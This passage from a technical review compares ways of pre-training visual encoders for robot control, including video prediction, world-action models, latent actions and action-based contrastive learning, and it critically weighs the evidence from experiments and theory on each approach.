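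Suppose an image depends on the state of the task, $s$, and on something irrelevant, $c$, such as the colour of the table. The encoder turns the image into features $f(s, c)$. If the agent trains with tables of many colours, it makes mistakes when a change in colour affects the features in the same way as a change in $s$. Training reduces these mistakes, so the encoder learns to ignore colour, usually including colours it hasn't seen.

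If the table always has the colour $c_0$, training only ever involves $f(s, c_0)$. Any other encoder $g$ that gives the same features for that table has the same training loss $L$:

$$f(s, c_0) = g(s, c_0) \text{ for every } s \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(f) = L(g)$$

One of the two might give sensible features for a darker table and the other nonsense, but nothing in the training favours the sensible one. Pre-training on varied images can favour it. DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million images, which presumably include dark wood and wet roads at night. Full fine-tuning on images of a single table can then undo this benefit, because that training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it.

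The table-top experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because the same agents took both tests. The encoder trained from scratch did best with new objects and positions, but failed when the table changed as well. The two studies also differ in encoder size and in the features they passed to the agent, but those differences can't explain a reversal within one experiment. But the evidence comes from only one change of table and a few kinds of weather, with three training runs for each encoder.

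*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports a similar result for a world model. Background changes reduced the success of the version trained from scratch by 29.4% on average, while the version using DINOv2 improved by 3.1%. But DINOv2 alone was not enough, since an earlier model that planned directly on its features was not robust to the same changes. *JEPA-Bisim* added a second encoder that keeps only the information relevant to control.

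Sceptics also suggest varying the training images artificially. Hansen and colleagues trained policies on DeepMind Control tasks with fixed colours, then tested them with random colours or with moving video in the background. Altering the colours of the training images gave the small network a score of 53.1 on random colours, against 37.2 for the best frozen encoder. Blending in unrelated photographs worked best for video backgrounds, scoring 46.6 against 9.2. Each alteration helped most with the change it resembled, possibly because training had made that kind of change familiar.

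The frozen encoders' low scores also show that pre-training doesn't guarantee robustness to new kinds of change. MVP and R3M, whose pre-training had not included altered colours, were no more robust than the small network with random shift alone. Jones and colleagues don't mention altering images when training their own baseline, so it is unclear how much of its collapse a better training method would have prevented.

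However, researchers can only imitate changes they have thought of, and some are hard to imitate. A policy trained in a simulator receives no real camera images until it runs on a robot. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) describes policies that transfer from simulator to robot without further training. They use a frozen pre-trained encoder, partly to save computing time and partly because updating it could tie its features to the simulator's appearance.

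## The view that models should learn by predicting video

Much of the sceptics' evidence came from encoders trained on single images, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and MVP. Supporters of video prediction think that still images leave out the information most important for control. A photograph of a hand beside a mug doesn't show whether the hand is about to lift the mug or has just put it down, or what will happen to the coffee if the hand jerks. Video shows both motion and consequences without labels, because later frames show what followed from earlier ones.

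Tests of video recognition support the claim that image models miss motion. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the video encoder V-JEPA, reports that large image models fall short on tasks requiring fine-grained motion understanding. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, measured the gap by training small classifiers on frozen encoders. On Something-Something v2, a set of clips in which one frame rarely reveals the action, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2 and 49.9% for SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP. Part of this lead is probably due to V-JEPA 2's training videos, which included clips from Something-Something v2. On Diving-48, a motion test not among its training sources, V-JEPA 2 led DINOv2 by a smaller margin, 90.1% to 82.5%.

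However, recognising an action is easier than performing it. Kim and colleagues found that adding time to the objective improved policies trained by behaviour cloning in Atari games. In robotics, researchers have used video prediction to train image encoders, build models for planning, and build the policy itself.

### Filling in a later frame

*Spatiotemporal Predictive Pre-training for Robotic Motor Control* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces STP, a small change to masked autoencoding that adds a second frame.

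Each training example is a pair of frames from a first-person video, 16 frames apart. STP hides 75% of the patches in the earlier frame and 95% of those in the later one, which leaves only about 10 of the later frame's 196 patches visible. The same encoder processes each frame separately. One decoder reconstructs the earlier frame from its own visible patches, as in ordinary MAE. Another reconstructs the later frame from its ten visible patches and the features of the earlier frame. With $I_c$ and $I_f$ for the hidden patches of the current and future frames, and hats for the reconstructions, the loss is

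$$L_{\text{STP}} = \text{MSE}(\hat{I}_c, I_c) + \text{MSE}(\hat{I}_f, I_f)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The ten patches serve as a hint about which of several possible futures came next. When Yang and colleagues replaced the hint with a written description of the action, the average score on their simulated tasks fell from 63.7 to 55.4.

The trained encoder still takes one image at a time, so it can't detect motion by itself. The training can only make it more likely to keep details that help predict motion.

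Yang and colleagues also trained an MAE encoder of the same size on the same 3.8 million clips, so their comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than most. They froze both encoders and trained new policies by behaviour cloning on 19 simulated tasks. STP averaged 63.7 and MAE 59.6. When STP was trained only to predict the later frame, without the loss for reconstructing the earlier one, its average fell to 57.4, below MAE's. Continuing the pre-training on images from the task itself raised STP to 76.4 and MAE to 72.5, gains much larger than the original gap between the two methods.

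The team then tested policies on low-cost real arms, with 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks. The success rate was 49.3% with STP and 40.7% with MAE. In an unseen scene with extra objects on the table, the rate was 46.3% with STP and 35.3% with MAE. The tasks and robot were the same as in training, so only the scene was new.

The real-robot comparison is less controlled than the simulated one, because its STP encoder started from weights trained on ImageNet and its MAE encoder did not. MAE's larger drop in the new scene also came almost entirely from one task, picking up a holder and passing it between two arms, where its success rate fell from 45.0% to 16.7%.

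### Predicting features and planning with them

Assran and colleagues, like van den Oord and colleagues, train a network to predict features instead of pixels, so that it can ignore unpredictable detail such as the leaves on a tree.

V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into blocks that are 16 pixels square and two frames long, and removes some of them. The encoder $E$ processes what remains of the clip, $x$, and a predictor $P$ estimates the features of the missing blocks, whose positions are $m$. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar{E}$, which processes the complete clip $y$:

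$$L_{\text{V-JEPA}} = \lVert P(m, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the loss sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. The slow copy helps prevent collapse, as in DINO. The largest version has a billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of video.

This training teaches the encoder how scenes change, but not what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and train a new predictor with 300 million weights on just under 62 hours of recordings from DROID. The predictor receives the features of the frames so far, the state of the gripper and the next action, and estimates the features of the next frame. Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings need no description of the task, and they include failed attempts because a failed grasp also shows what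 an action leads to. The loss covers predictions one and two steps ahead. The predictor makes the two-step prediction from its own first estimate, which trains it to limit the build-up of errors.

The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, has no policy network and chooses its actions by search. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into features $z_g$. The program draws 800 candidate actions at random, predicts the features that each would produce from the present state $s$ and features $z$, and measures how far they are from the goal:

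$$D(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones near them and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the winning action, takes another picture and starts again. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, and collected no training data in either. The rooms and objects were new, but the robot was a familiar type because DROID also uses Franka arms. The baseline was Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on DROID. The table shows success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

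| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

These are strong results for 62 hours of robot data, but the system had human help. For picking up and placing, people gave it two pictures of intermediate stages, including one of the gripper already holding the object, and it moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions to find one that worked. Camera position matters because the system has to infer the directions of the arm's movements from the image, which is hard when the base of the robot is out of view.

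In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report a 20-point improvement over V-JEPA 2 in grasping success on a real robot. V-JEPA 2's loss covers only the missing blocks, so it does not directly train the features of the visible ones. V-JEPA 2.1 applies the loss to the visible blocks as well, and to several intermediate layers of the encoder. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this ties each feature vector to its exact place and time in the clip. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also used a larger model and more data, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

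Two other groups have used V-JEPA 2.1 as a baseline in simulation, with weaker results. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), it succeeded in 35.2% of 108 cases with a robot arm and in none of the 30 that involved placing an object. In *Touch-JEPA* (2026), it succeeded in 54% of attempts at lifting and 46% at placing. Both papers introduce rival methods, which scored above 80% overall, and researchers usually take more care over their own method than over a baseline. The encoder also explains at most part of the low score in *Slot-JEPA*, because a variant that kept V-JEPA 2.1's patch features and its measure of distance to the goal reached 58.3%.

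### Turning a video generator into a policy

V-JEPA 2-AC has to search because it predicts the results of actions but doesn't propose any. A world-action model predicts both the coming video and the actions that go with it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces DreamZero, a world-action model built from Wan2.1, a network with 14 billion weights that generates video from a picture and a text prompt.

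Generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it in steps. In training, a program mixes a real clip $y$ with noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network $f$ learns to predict the direction from the clip to the noise, given the current image $o$ and the instruction $l$:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L(y) = \lVert f(y_t, t, o, l) - (\epsilon - y) \rVert^2$$

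To generate a clip, the program starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards to $t = 0$. The same loss works when $y$ is a sequence of motor commands.

DreamZero removes the noise from 1.6 seconds of video and from the matching commands together. In terms of probabilities, this combines two predictions:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

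The generator has already learned most of the video term from web video. The robot data are needed mainly to learn the action term, which is inverse dynamics, or recovering the commands that would produce a given video. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

The robot data were about 500 hours of teleoperation with an AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places. Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero in other places with new objects, and measured task progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. On tasks in the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2%, against 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, against 16.3%. The rival models had learned from thousands of hours of other robot data before training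 on the same 500 hours.

In another test, a separate DreamZero trained on DROID attempted 20 tasks involving verbs absent from that dataset. Its average progress was 49%, but it completed only nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%). The two vision-language-action models completed five and three.

Video without action labels also helped. Training on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks raised DreamZero's progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. Training on 20 minutes of video from a different two-armed robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are about 8 to 10 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tasks were also no longer wholly unfamiliar, since the model had learned from videos of them.

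Most of DreamZero's failures began in the generated video, and the robot carried out whatever the video showed. This may be why model size mattered so much. In a smaller experiment with easy pick-and-place tasks, a version with 14 billion weights reached 50% progress and one with 5 billion reached 21%. Without optimisation, the larger model took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement on a single processor. Ye and colleagues got it to run seven times a second, but on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors.

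### Leaving out the generated video

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot needs to generate video at all. They suspected that predicting video helps mainly by improving the features during training, as an ordinary pre-training objective would.

Their model adds a 1-billion-weight action network to Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion weights. Training uses the loss above for both actions and video, but the action network receives features of only the current frame, not future ones. When the robot is running, the program drops the future frames and passes the current one through the video network once. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues built two versions that do generate video and one trained only on actions. The table gives success rates in per cent on RoboTwin, a set of over 50 simulated two-arm tasks, and on LIBERO.

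| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no generated video | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM trained without the video loss | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Omitting the generated video barely lowered scores, but omitting the video loss lowered them by 4 to 8 points. On a real robot that learned to fold towels from 60 hours of demonstrations, the version without the video loss succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM responded in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first.

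All four versions started from Wan2.2, so the last row measures only the value of further video training on robot data, not how well a model would do without any video pre-training. The tests also contained little unfamiliar material. LIBERO used the same tasks as in training, and 25,000 of the 27,500 RoboTwin training demonstrations came from scenes with the same kinds of random variation as the test.

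*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison in less familiar conditions. It used the same video generator and an action network of the same size, trained them on DROID and tested them on new tasks in new environments. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials, and a version that first generated future video succeeded in 96.7%. On a real arm, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Fast-WAM could often begin a task that it failed to finish. For example, when it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three.

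The gap was smaller on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions or the instructions in LIBERO's tasks. Averaged over these changes, Fast-WAM scored 44.5% and the version that generated video scored 51.6%. But both versions succeeded in less than 3% of trials when the objects started in new positions.

Kapoor and colleagues think that the current frame is compatible with several futures, and that the action network needs features that single one out. Their method, iWAM, provides such features without producing a video. A single ordinary noise-removal step would give features of an average future, so the team first trains the video model to cover many steps in one. Because generation is reversible, each clip corresponds to one particular sample of noise. During training, iWAM recovers this noise for the demonstrated clip, runs the video model once from it, and passes the model's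 intermediate features to the action network. When the robot is running, iWAM starts from random noise and again runs the video model once.

It succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, with about a sixth of the delay of the version that generates video first. A variant with a faster action network succeeded in 85.0% of trials on the real arm. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems to hold when the test resembles the training data. In new environments, the robot appears to need information about one specific future, but not the finished video. The tests covered only three simulated and three real tasks, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

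### Pixels or features

Assran and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of prediction directly by also planning with Cosmos, a video generator they had fine-tuned on DROID. In one laboratory, planning with Cosmos failed in every trial of picking up and placing a cup, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80%. But the search with Cosmos covered only a tenth as many candidates and still took four minutes per action, so a full attempt took over an hour. The experiment is good evidence that planning with features takes less computation, but it doesn't show that Cosmos would lead to worse actions if the search were equally thorough.

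*Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Its model, SPAR, starts from a vision-language model and adds one network that outputs actions and another that predicts a future frame. The two networks don't exchange information, so the prediction can help the actions only by improving the features they share. The researchers discard the prediction network before the robot runs. They trained SPAR on 230 hours of DROID and on first-person video of people, fine-tuned it on LIBERO, and changed only the form of the predicted frame.

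They tested each version on LIBERO-Plus, which applies seven kinds of change to LIBERO, including new lighting, backgrounds and object layouts. The average success rate was 76.2% with SigLIP2 features as the target, 75.6% with features from the vision encoder of the Qwen vision-language model, and 74.9% with DINOv2 features. It was only 60.0% with the compressed code that Wan uses to reconstruct video. DINOv2 features did best with sensor noise and new layouts, and Qwen features did best with new lighting and backgrounds.

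A gap of about 15 points is strong evidence for predicting features in a model like SPAR. It is weaker evidence against video generators, because SPAR's backbone had learned from images and text, not from Wan's encoding of video. DreamZero and iWAM start from networks that were trained on such encodings from the start, and both did well in new environments.

*Ego Guidance* also found that predicting four future frames instead of one raised the average only from 74.3% to 74.6%, which does not fit well with the argument from motion. A single later frame shows the outcome of an action but little of the movement in between, so the outcome may be more useful than the movement.

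The type of video also mattered. SPAR performed worse when unfiltered Ego4D clips were added to its training than when it was trained on robot data alone. Adding only the quarter of the footage with a steady camera and visible hands improved its performance in the later stages of fine-tuning. With another collection of first-person video, success on LIBERO-Plus rose steadily as the amount of video increased from zero to 1,500 hours, while success on the original LIBERO tasks hardly changed.

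On a real two-armed robot, SPAR completed 20 of 50 trials, against 22 for π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model. For this test, SPAR had learned from about 8,000 hours of robot data, plus 57 to 220 demonstrations of each task. When the lighting, tablecloth or nearby objects changed in two of the tasks, SPAR completed 26 of 60 trials and π0.5 completed 28. SPAR was better than π0.5 at moving a cucumber but worse at passing a flower from one arm to the other, so its robustness in simulation didn't carry over consistently to the real robot.

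### Comparing whole systems with encoders

DreamZero and V-JEPA 2-AC differ from a frozen encoder such as VC-1 in almost every respect, so a difference in performance cannot be attributed to video prediction alone.

| System | Weights | Robot data | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP, real arms | 86 million, plus a policy | 50 demonstrations per task | Scene |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 1.3 billion | 62 hours | Rooms and objects |
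| DreamZero | 14 billion | About 500 hours | Rooms and objects, sometimes tasks |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 6 billion | 27,500 simulated demonstrations | Very little |
| iWAM, DROID | 6 billion | DROID, after filtering | Environments and tasks |

The larger systems also learned from more video, and they can adjust their visual features to robot data or learn separately how actions change those features. A frozen encoder with a small policy has neither advantage. Ye and colleagues did control for size in one experiment by enlarging a vision-language-action model to match DreamZero. Neither the enlarged model nor the smaller version made any progress, so the comparison can't show whether size helps such models or whether a better training recipe would have worked.

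RoboTwin results depend heavily on the choice of test. Fast-WAM scored 91.8% after training on all the tasks. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) reports results on seven RoboTwin tasks held out of training, where the robot's only guide was a video of a person doing the task. The best system succeeded 42.3% of the time. It started from a policy trained for two-armed robots, while the runner-up, at 36.4%, started from a video model. The paper describes this as a comparison between complete systems, so we can't conclude from the roughly six-point gap which kind of pre-training was better.

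Even the instructions can differ between the methods being compared. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compares a planner that predicts features with vision-language-action models on a real Franka arm. The planner receives a picture of the goal, which the researchers make by moving the robot and placing the object by hand, while the other models receive a sentence.

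## The view that pre-training needs actions

Even systems built on video prediction, such as V-JEPA 2-AC and DreamZero, needed some recorded actions, but they learned from video first and from actions later. Supporters of action-based pre-training think actions should be introduced earlier. In a video of a busy kitchen, the robot could have caused only a few of the many movements, and an encoder trained without actions may retain information about the wrong ones.

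Misra and colleagues provided the theory behind this view. They proved that pre-training on video alone can be enough when nothing irrelevant moves in the background, but that irrelevant motion removes this guarantee.

### Hidden states and background noise

Their model separates what matters for control from everything else in the image. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states $s$, which might specify the agent's position and the direction it faces. The agent sees only an observation $x$, an image that depends on the state. One state can produce many images, but each image comes from only one state, so a perfect encoder could always work out the state from the image.

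Some of the variation between images is new at every step, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Other variation carries over from one step to the next. Geese behind a pavement are close to where they were a moment ago, but they don't react to the agent or affect its state. Misra and colleagues call this kind of variation exogenous noise, written $\xi$. If $a_t$ is the action at time $t$,

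$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t), \qquad \xi_{t+1} \sim T_\xi(\xi_t), \qquad x_t \sim q(s_t, \xi_t)$$

Here $T$ and $T_\xi$ describe how the state and the noise change, and $q$ describes how the two together produce an image. An ideal encoder outputs $s$ and discards $\xi$. An oncoming car is not exogenous noise for a driving agent, because it can affect what happens to the agent.

The encoders in this theory have a limited number of possible outputs and stay frozen after training on video. A reinforcement learning algorithm then treats each output as a state.

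### When video is enough

Without exogenous noise, temporal contrast and forward prediction both recover the hidden state. The proof assumes that the videos cover every state the agent can reach, that the people or agents in them don't base their actions on noise, and that the networks are flexible enough to represent the right answer. It also assumes that any two states lead to measurably different futures, which is usually true in a maze, where some squares are reachable from one position but not from another.

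Let $S$ be the number of hidden states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $n$ the number of videos. Each reachable state appears at its time step in at least a share $\eta$ of the videos, and $\beta$ measures the smallest difference between the futures of any two states. For forward prediction, the probability that the encoder mislabels an image of a given state is at most

$$\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,|\Phi|}{\delta}}$$

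where $|\Phi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of encoders and predictors that training can choose from, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as much video halves this limit. Rare states are expensive, since halving $\eta$ means that the same limit requires 16 times as much video.

The benefit comes when the agent starts to practise. Existing algorithms that learn vision and control together need more practice when the set of possible encoders is larger, but an agent with the pre-trained encoder does not.

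Temporal contrast has a similar guarantee, but its $\beta$ is never larger than the one for forward prediction and may be much smaller. However, it only makes a yes-or-no prediction about two frames, while forward prediction models a whole image and so needs a more complex predictor. The theory therefore doesn't show that either method is better in general. Misra and colleagues found no such guarantee for autoencoding, in which a network compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and they left the question open.

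### Why background movement removes the guarantee

The proof for the noisy case uses a family of simple environments. Each can be pictured as a panel of $d$ lamps, each on or off at random. The agent controls one lamp and gets a reward of 1 if that lamp is on after a single move. It has two buttons, and the right one to press depends on whether the lamp is on now. Every other lamp switches with probability 1/3, whatever the agent does. In the videos, the player presses the two buttons in proportions that make the controlled lamp also switch with probability 1/3.

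The videos therefore look the same whichever lamp the agent controls, and no amount of footage is enough to identify that lamp. If the recordings included the button presses, it would soon be clear which lamp it is, because only that one responds to them.

An encoder trained on video alone is safe only if it keeps track of every lamp, and $d$ lamps have $2^d$ combinations. If it has just $L$ possible outputs, it has to give some different panels the same output. Misra and colleagues show that for at least one choice of controlled lamp, the policy then falls short of the best possible reward by more than

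$$\frac{2^d - L}{2d \cdot 2^d}$$

which is at least $1/(4d)$ if $L$ is no more than half of $2^d$. With 25 lamps, an encoder with 16.8 million outputs can still cost the agent one percentage point of reward. An encoder trained with actions would need only two outputs, one for on and one for off.

Neither more video nor more practice helps, because the agent sees the panel only through the frozen encoder. A larger encoder could record the state of every lamp, but the agent would then have to learn what to do for each possible output, and the number of outputs grows exponentially with the number of lamps. In this sense, learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions.

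### Two encoders with the same contrastive loss

Some objectives are more vulnerable to exogenous noise than others. Misra and colleagues show this with an example of two lamps, one controlled and one that blinks by itself. The encoder can output only a single 0 or 1, so it can represent only one lamp. It should represent the controlled lamp, $s$, rather than the blinking lamp, $\xi$.

The image has $m+2$ pixels. One shows $s$ exactly and another shows $\xi$ exactly. Of the remaining $m$ pixels, $l$ are copies of $\xi$ and $m-l$ are copies of $s$, each correct 80% of the time. In the videos, the player always switches the controlled lamp, so both lamps change at every step.

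Temporal contrast trains an encoder to distinguish real pairs of consecutive frames from random pairs. The outputs of the right and wrong encoders both always change in a real pair and change half the time in a random one. The two encoders therefore have the same loss for every value of $l$, even if only one of the unreliable pixels shows noise.

Forward prediction has to predict the pixels of the next frame, so it matters how many of them each lamp explains. Measured as the excess over the best possible prediction, the losses are

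$$\ell_{\text{right}} = \ln 2 + 0.193\,l, \qquad \ell_{\text{wrong}} = \ln 2 + 0.193\,(m-l)$$

The $\ln 2$ is the loss from guessing the exact pixel of the other lamp. Each unreliable copy of that lamp adds 0.193, the difference between the uncertainty of a coin toss ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$) and that of a pixel known to be correct 80% of the time (0.500). With $m=10$ and $l=3$, the right encoder has a loss of 1.27 and the wrong one 2.04. With $l=7$, the two losses swap. Forward prediction therefore gives the right encoder a lower loss as long as noise makes up less than half of the image.

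### Tests with moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested these ideas in three simple environments. In GridWorld, an agent has 12 moves to reach a yellow key on a 12 by 12 grid. The other two use ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The player must kill a single monster in one and faces several in the other. To add exogenous noise, the researchers drew ten coloured diamonds over the image, each moving along a fixed path. They froze the encoders and trained policies on them by reinforcement learning, with three runs each.

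Without the diamonds, temporal contrast and forward prediction led to successful policies, while autoencoding worked in ViZDoom but not in GridWorld. With the diamonds, temporal contrast failed completely. A network trained to redraw the image from the features temporal contrast had learned reproduced the noise but left out important information about the agent's state. Forward prediction still worked, though much less well in GridWorld, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. Diamonds that jumped to random places at every step did little harm, as the theory predicts for noise that doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

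The best results came from ACRO, which trains the encoder by inverse dynamics on frames that may be several steps apart. It kept performing well as the researchers added diamonds, which don't help to predict the action.

The diamonds are a harsh test for temporal contrast because their regular movement makes consecutive frames easy to recognise. They may also be why the method did so much better in Atari games, where most of what moves on the screen matters to the player.

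### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that in some environments every compact, frozen encoder trained only on video will fail, but not that this happens in ordinary kitchens or games. The lamps are indistinguishable by design, but a robot arm looks and moves differently from the geese behind it. Misra and colleagues suggest that video may be enough if the agent's state predicts the future better than any other similarly compact information in the image. They expect this to be common in 3D games, where the player's actions usually cause most of the changes on screen.

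Real encoders also have far more capacity than those in the theorem. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 continuous numbers, so it could represent both the arm and the geese, and the policy could then pick out the arm. V-JEPA 2 supports this possibility, since its encoder learned from video without actions and stayed frozen while a predictor learned to use it for planning grasps. The theorem also doesn't cover fine-tuning, which lets the agent recover information that pre-training discarded.

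More varied video may help as well. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) proved that video without actions can be enough if it comes from two agents that behave differently. Suppose two agents start in the same place, and one goes left in 80% of its videos and the other in 30%. A network has to guess which agent's video a frame comes from. Geese that behave the same way in both sets of videos give no clue. The network's best strategy is to name the first agent when the frame shows the left side and the second agent otherwise, which is correct 75% of the time. To do this, it has to learn to tell left from right.

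The algorithm of Levine and colleagues extends this idea to longer episodes, but they tested it only on a toy problem. It requires the agents to differ in every situation where they have a choice, and the background to behave the same way for both. Home videos from the web would often break the second condition; for example, if each person films in their own kitchen, the tiles are enough to identify them.

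### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Another approach is to let a network invent its own action labels. A latent action model looks at two consecutive observations, $o$ and $o'$, and summarises the change between them in a short code $z$. A second network then predicts $o'$ from $o$ and $z$. The loss is

$$L = \lVert o' - \hat{o}'(o, z) \rVert^2, \qquad z = h(o, o')$$

where $h$ is the network that produces the code. The hope is that $z$ will represent the action, since the rest of the next frame is mostly predictable from the present one.

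Lee, Cho and colleagues show why this can go wrong in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026). If the background changes unpredictably, the second network can learn about the change only through $z$. They prove that, in a simplified linear version of the model, the $z$ with the lowest loss always contains some of this noise, which leaves less room for the action.

They also tested an existing latent action model on real robot recordings, using two versions of the same movement, one with the original robot and one with a simulated robot edited in. When the code came from a next frame that showed the simulated robot, the predicted frame showed the simulated robot too, although the current frame showed the original. The code had carried over the robot's appearance as well as its movement.

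A good encoder can reduce the problem, because the amount of noise depends on how strongly the features respond to background changes as well as how often those changes occur. Lee and colleagues found that with DINOv2 features, the model focused more on the parts of the image where the robot was handling objects.

Training on a small number of true actions also helps. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports significantly better policies when the model uses action labels for 2.5% of the data. *Segment to Focus* (2026) objects that this brings back the labels that latent actions were meant to replace, and looks for a method that doesn't need them. But labelling only one recording in 40 would still save most robotics groups a lot of work.

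### Pre-training on a robot's own actions

Robot recordings already contain the true actions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Robots Pre-train Robots*, used 36,000 recordings from DROID to train an encoder called MCR. Its loss has three parts. The first is contrastive and matches each image with the robot's joint readings and commands around that moment, using readings from another moment in the same recording as the non-match. Since both moments usually show the same table and walls, the encoder can't solve the task by recognising the room. The second part trains the encoder to predict the robot's action from the image, and the third is R3M's temporal contrast.

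Across 20 simulated tasks, policies trained by behaviour cloning with MCR's frozen encoder did 14.8% better than those using the strongest rival. On a real arm with three tasks, MCR succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, VC-1 in 13, R3M in 11, and MVP and a network trained from scratch in 10 each. Jiang and colleagues report a 76.9% improvement, which is MCR's relative gain over VC-1; the difference in success rate is 33 percentage points.

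Part of the gain came from the data, since R3M's average performance also improved when the team retrained it on DROID instead of human video. But actions seem to have made a further difference. On three tasks chosen to test the design, the full method averaged 83.2%. The average fell to 66.2% without the contrast between images and robot readings, 71.3% without action prediction, and 72.0% without temporal contrast. Temporal contrast, the part of the loss that needs no actions, therefore mattered almost as much as action prediction.

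Jiang and colleagues think MCR works because it focuses on the gripper and the relevant objects. They measured how much heat maps of each encoder's attention overlapped with the outlines of the gripper and objects, and this overlap correlated strongly with success (0.93). The correlation covers only a few encoders, and it doesn't show that better focus caused the better results.

### Human hands in place of robots

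DROID is tiny compared with the amount of video of people at work, so *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats human hand movements as actions. The paper trains its encoder, CAIP, on 32,041 hours of first-person human video and 88 hours of robot recordings.

For most of the video, software estimated the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand. CAIP represents an action as the movement of these points over the next 64 frames, or about two seconds, which takes 24,192 numbers. A small network compresses these numbers into one vector, and the image encoder produces another with the help of a written instruction. Training uses the SigLIP loss with hand movements in place of captions, so an image of a hand near a cup, for example, has to match the movement that followed. After training, the researchers discard the action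 network.

The researchers tested CAIP on a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. For each of six tasks, they trained a new policy on up to 200 demonstrations, keeping the encoder frozen. The average reported success rate was 76.0% with CAIP and 43.4% with SigLIP 2, the best of the eight other encoders. DINOv2 and MVP both averaged 42.0%, and R3M 17.4%. CAIP scored highest on every task except picking up fruit. Each result comes from 12 trials. The reported rates must include partial credit, because complete successes alone could not give scores such as 2.08%.

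On three of the tasks, they also changed the scene without retraining the policies. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Encoder | Original scene | Extra light | Dimmer light | Two extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 vision encoder | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

CAIP had the highest score in every condition, but it still lost between 35% and 47% of its original score, so learning from actions didn't make the encoder insensitive to lighting. The Qwen encoder lost between 21% and 38%, though its original score was much lower.

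Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain to action-based pre-training because CAIP beat a SigLIP 2 model larger than the one it started from. That comparison rules out model size as the explanation, but the gain could still come from the training data. CAIP had seen about 32,000 hours of people handling objects, roughly nine times as much first-person video as R3M, whereas SigLIP 2 had learned from web images. A fairer test would be to train another encoder on the same video without giving it the hand movements.

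How an encoder learns from actions matters too. The team also tried two ways of predicting the hand movement directly from the image, and neither gave useful features. One image is compatible with many movements over the next two seconds, but a contrastive loss only requires the encoder to score the true movement higher than the others in the batch. Direct prediction did help Jiang and colleagues, but their encoder had to predict only a single robot command.

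### Recovering actions from game videos

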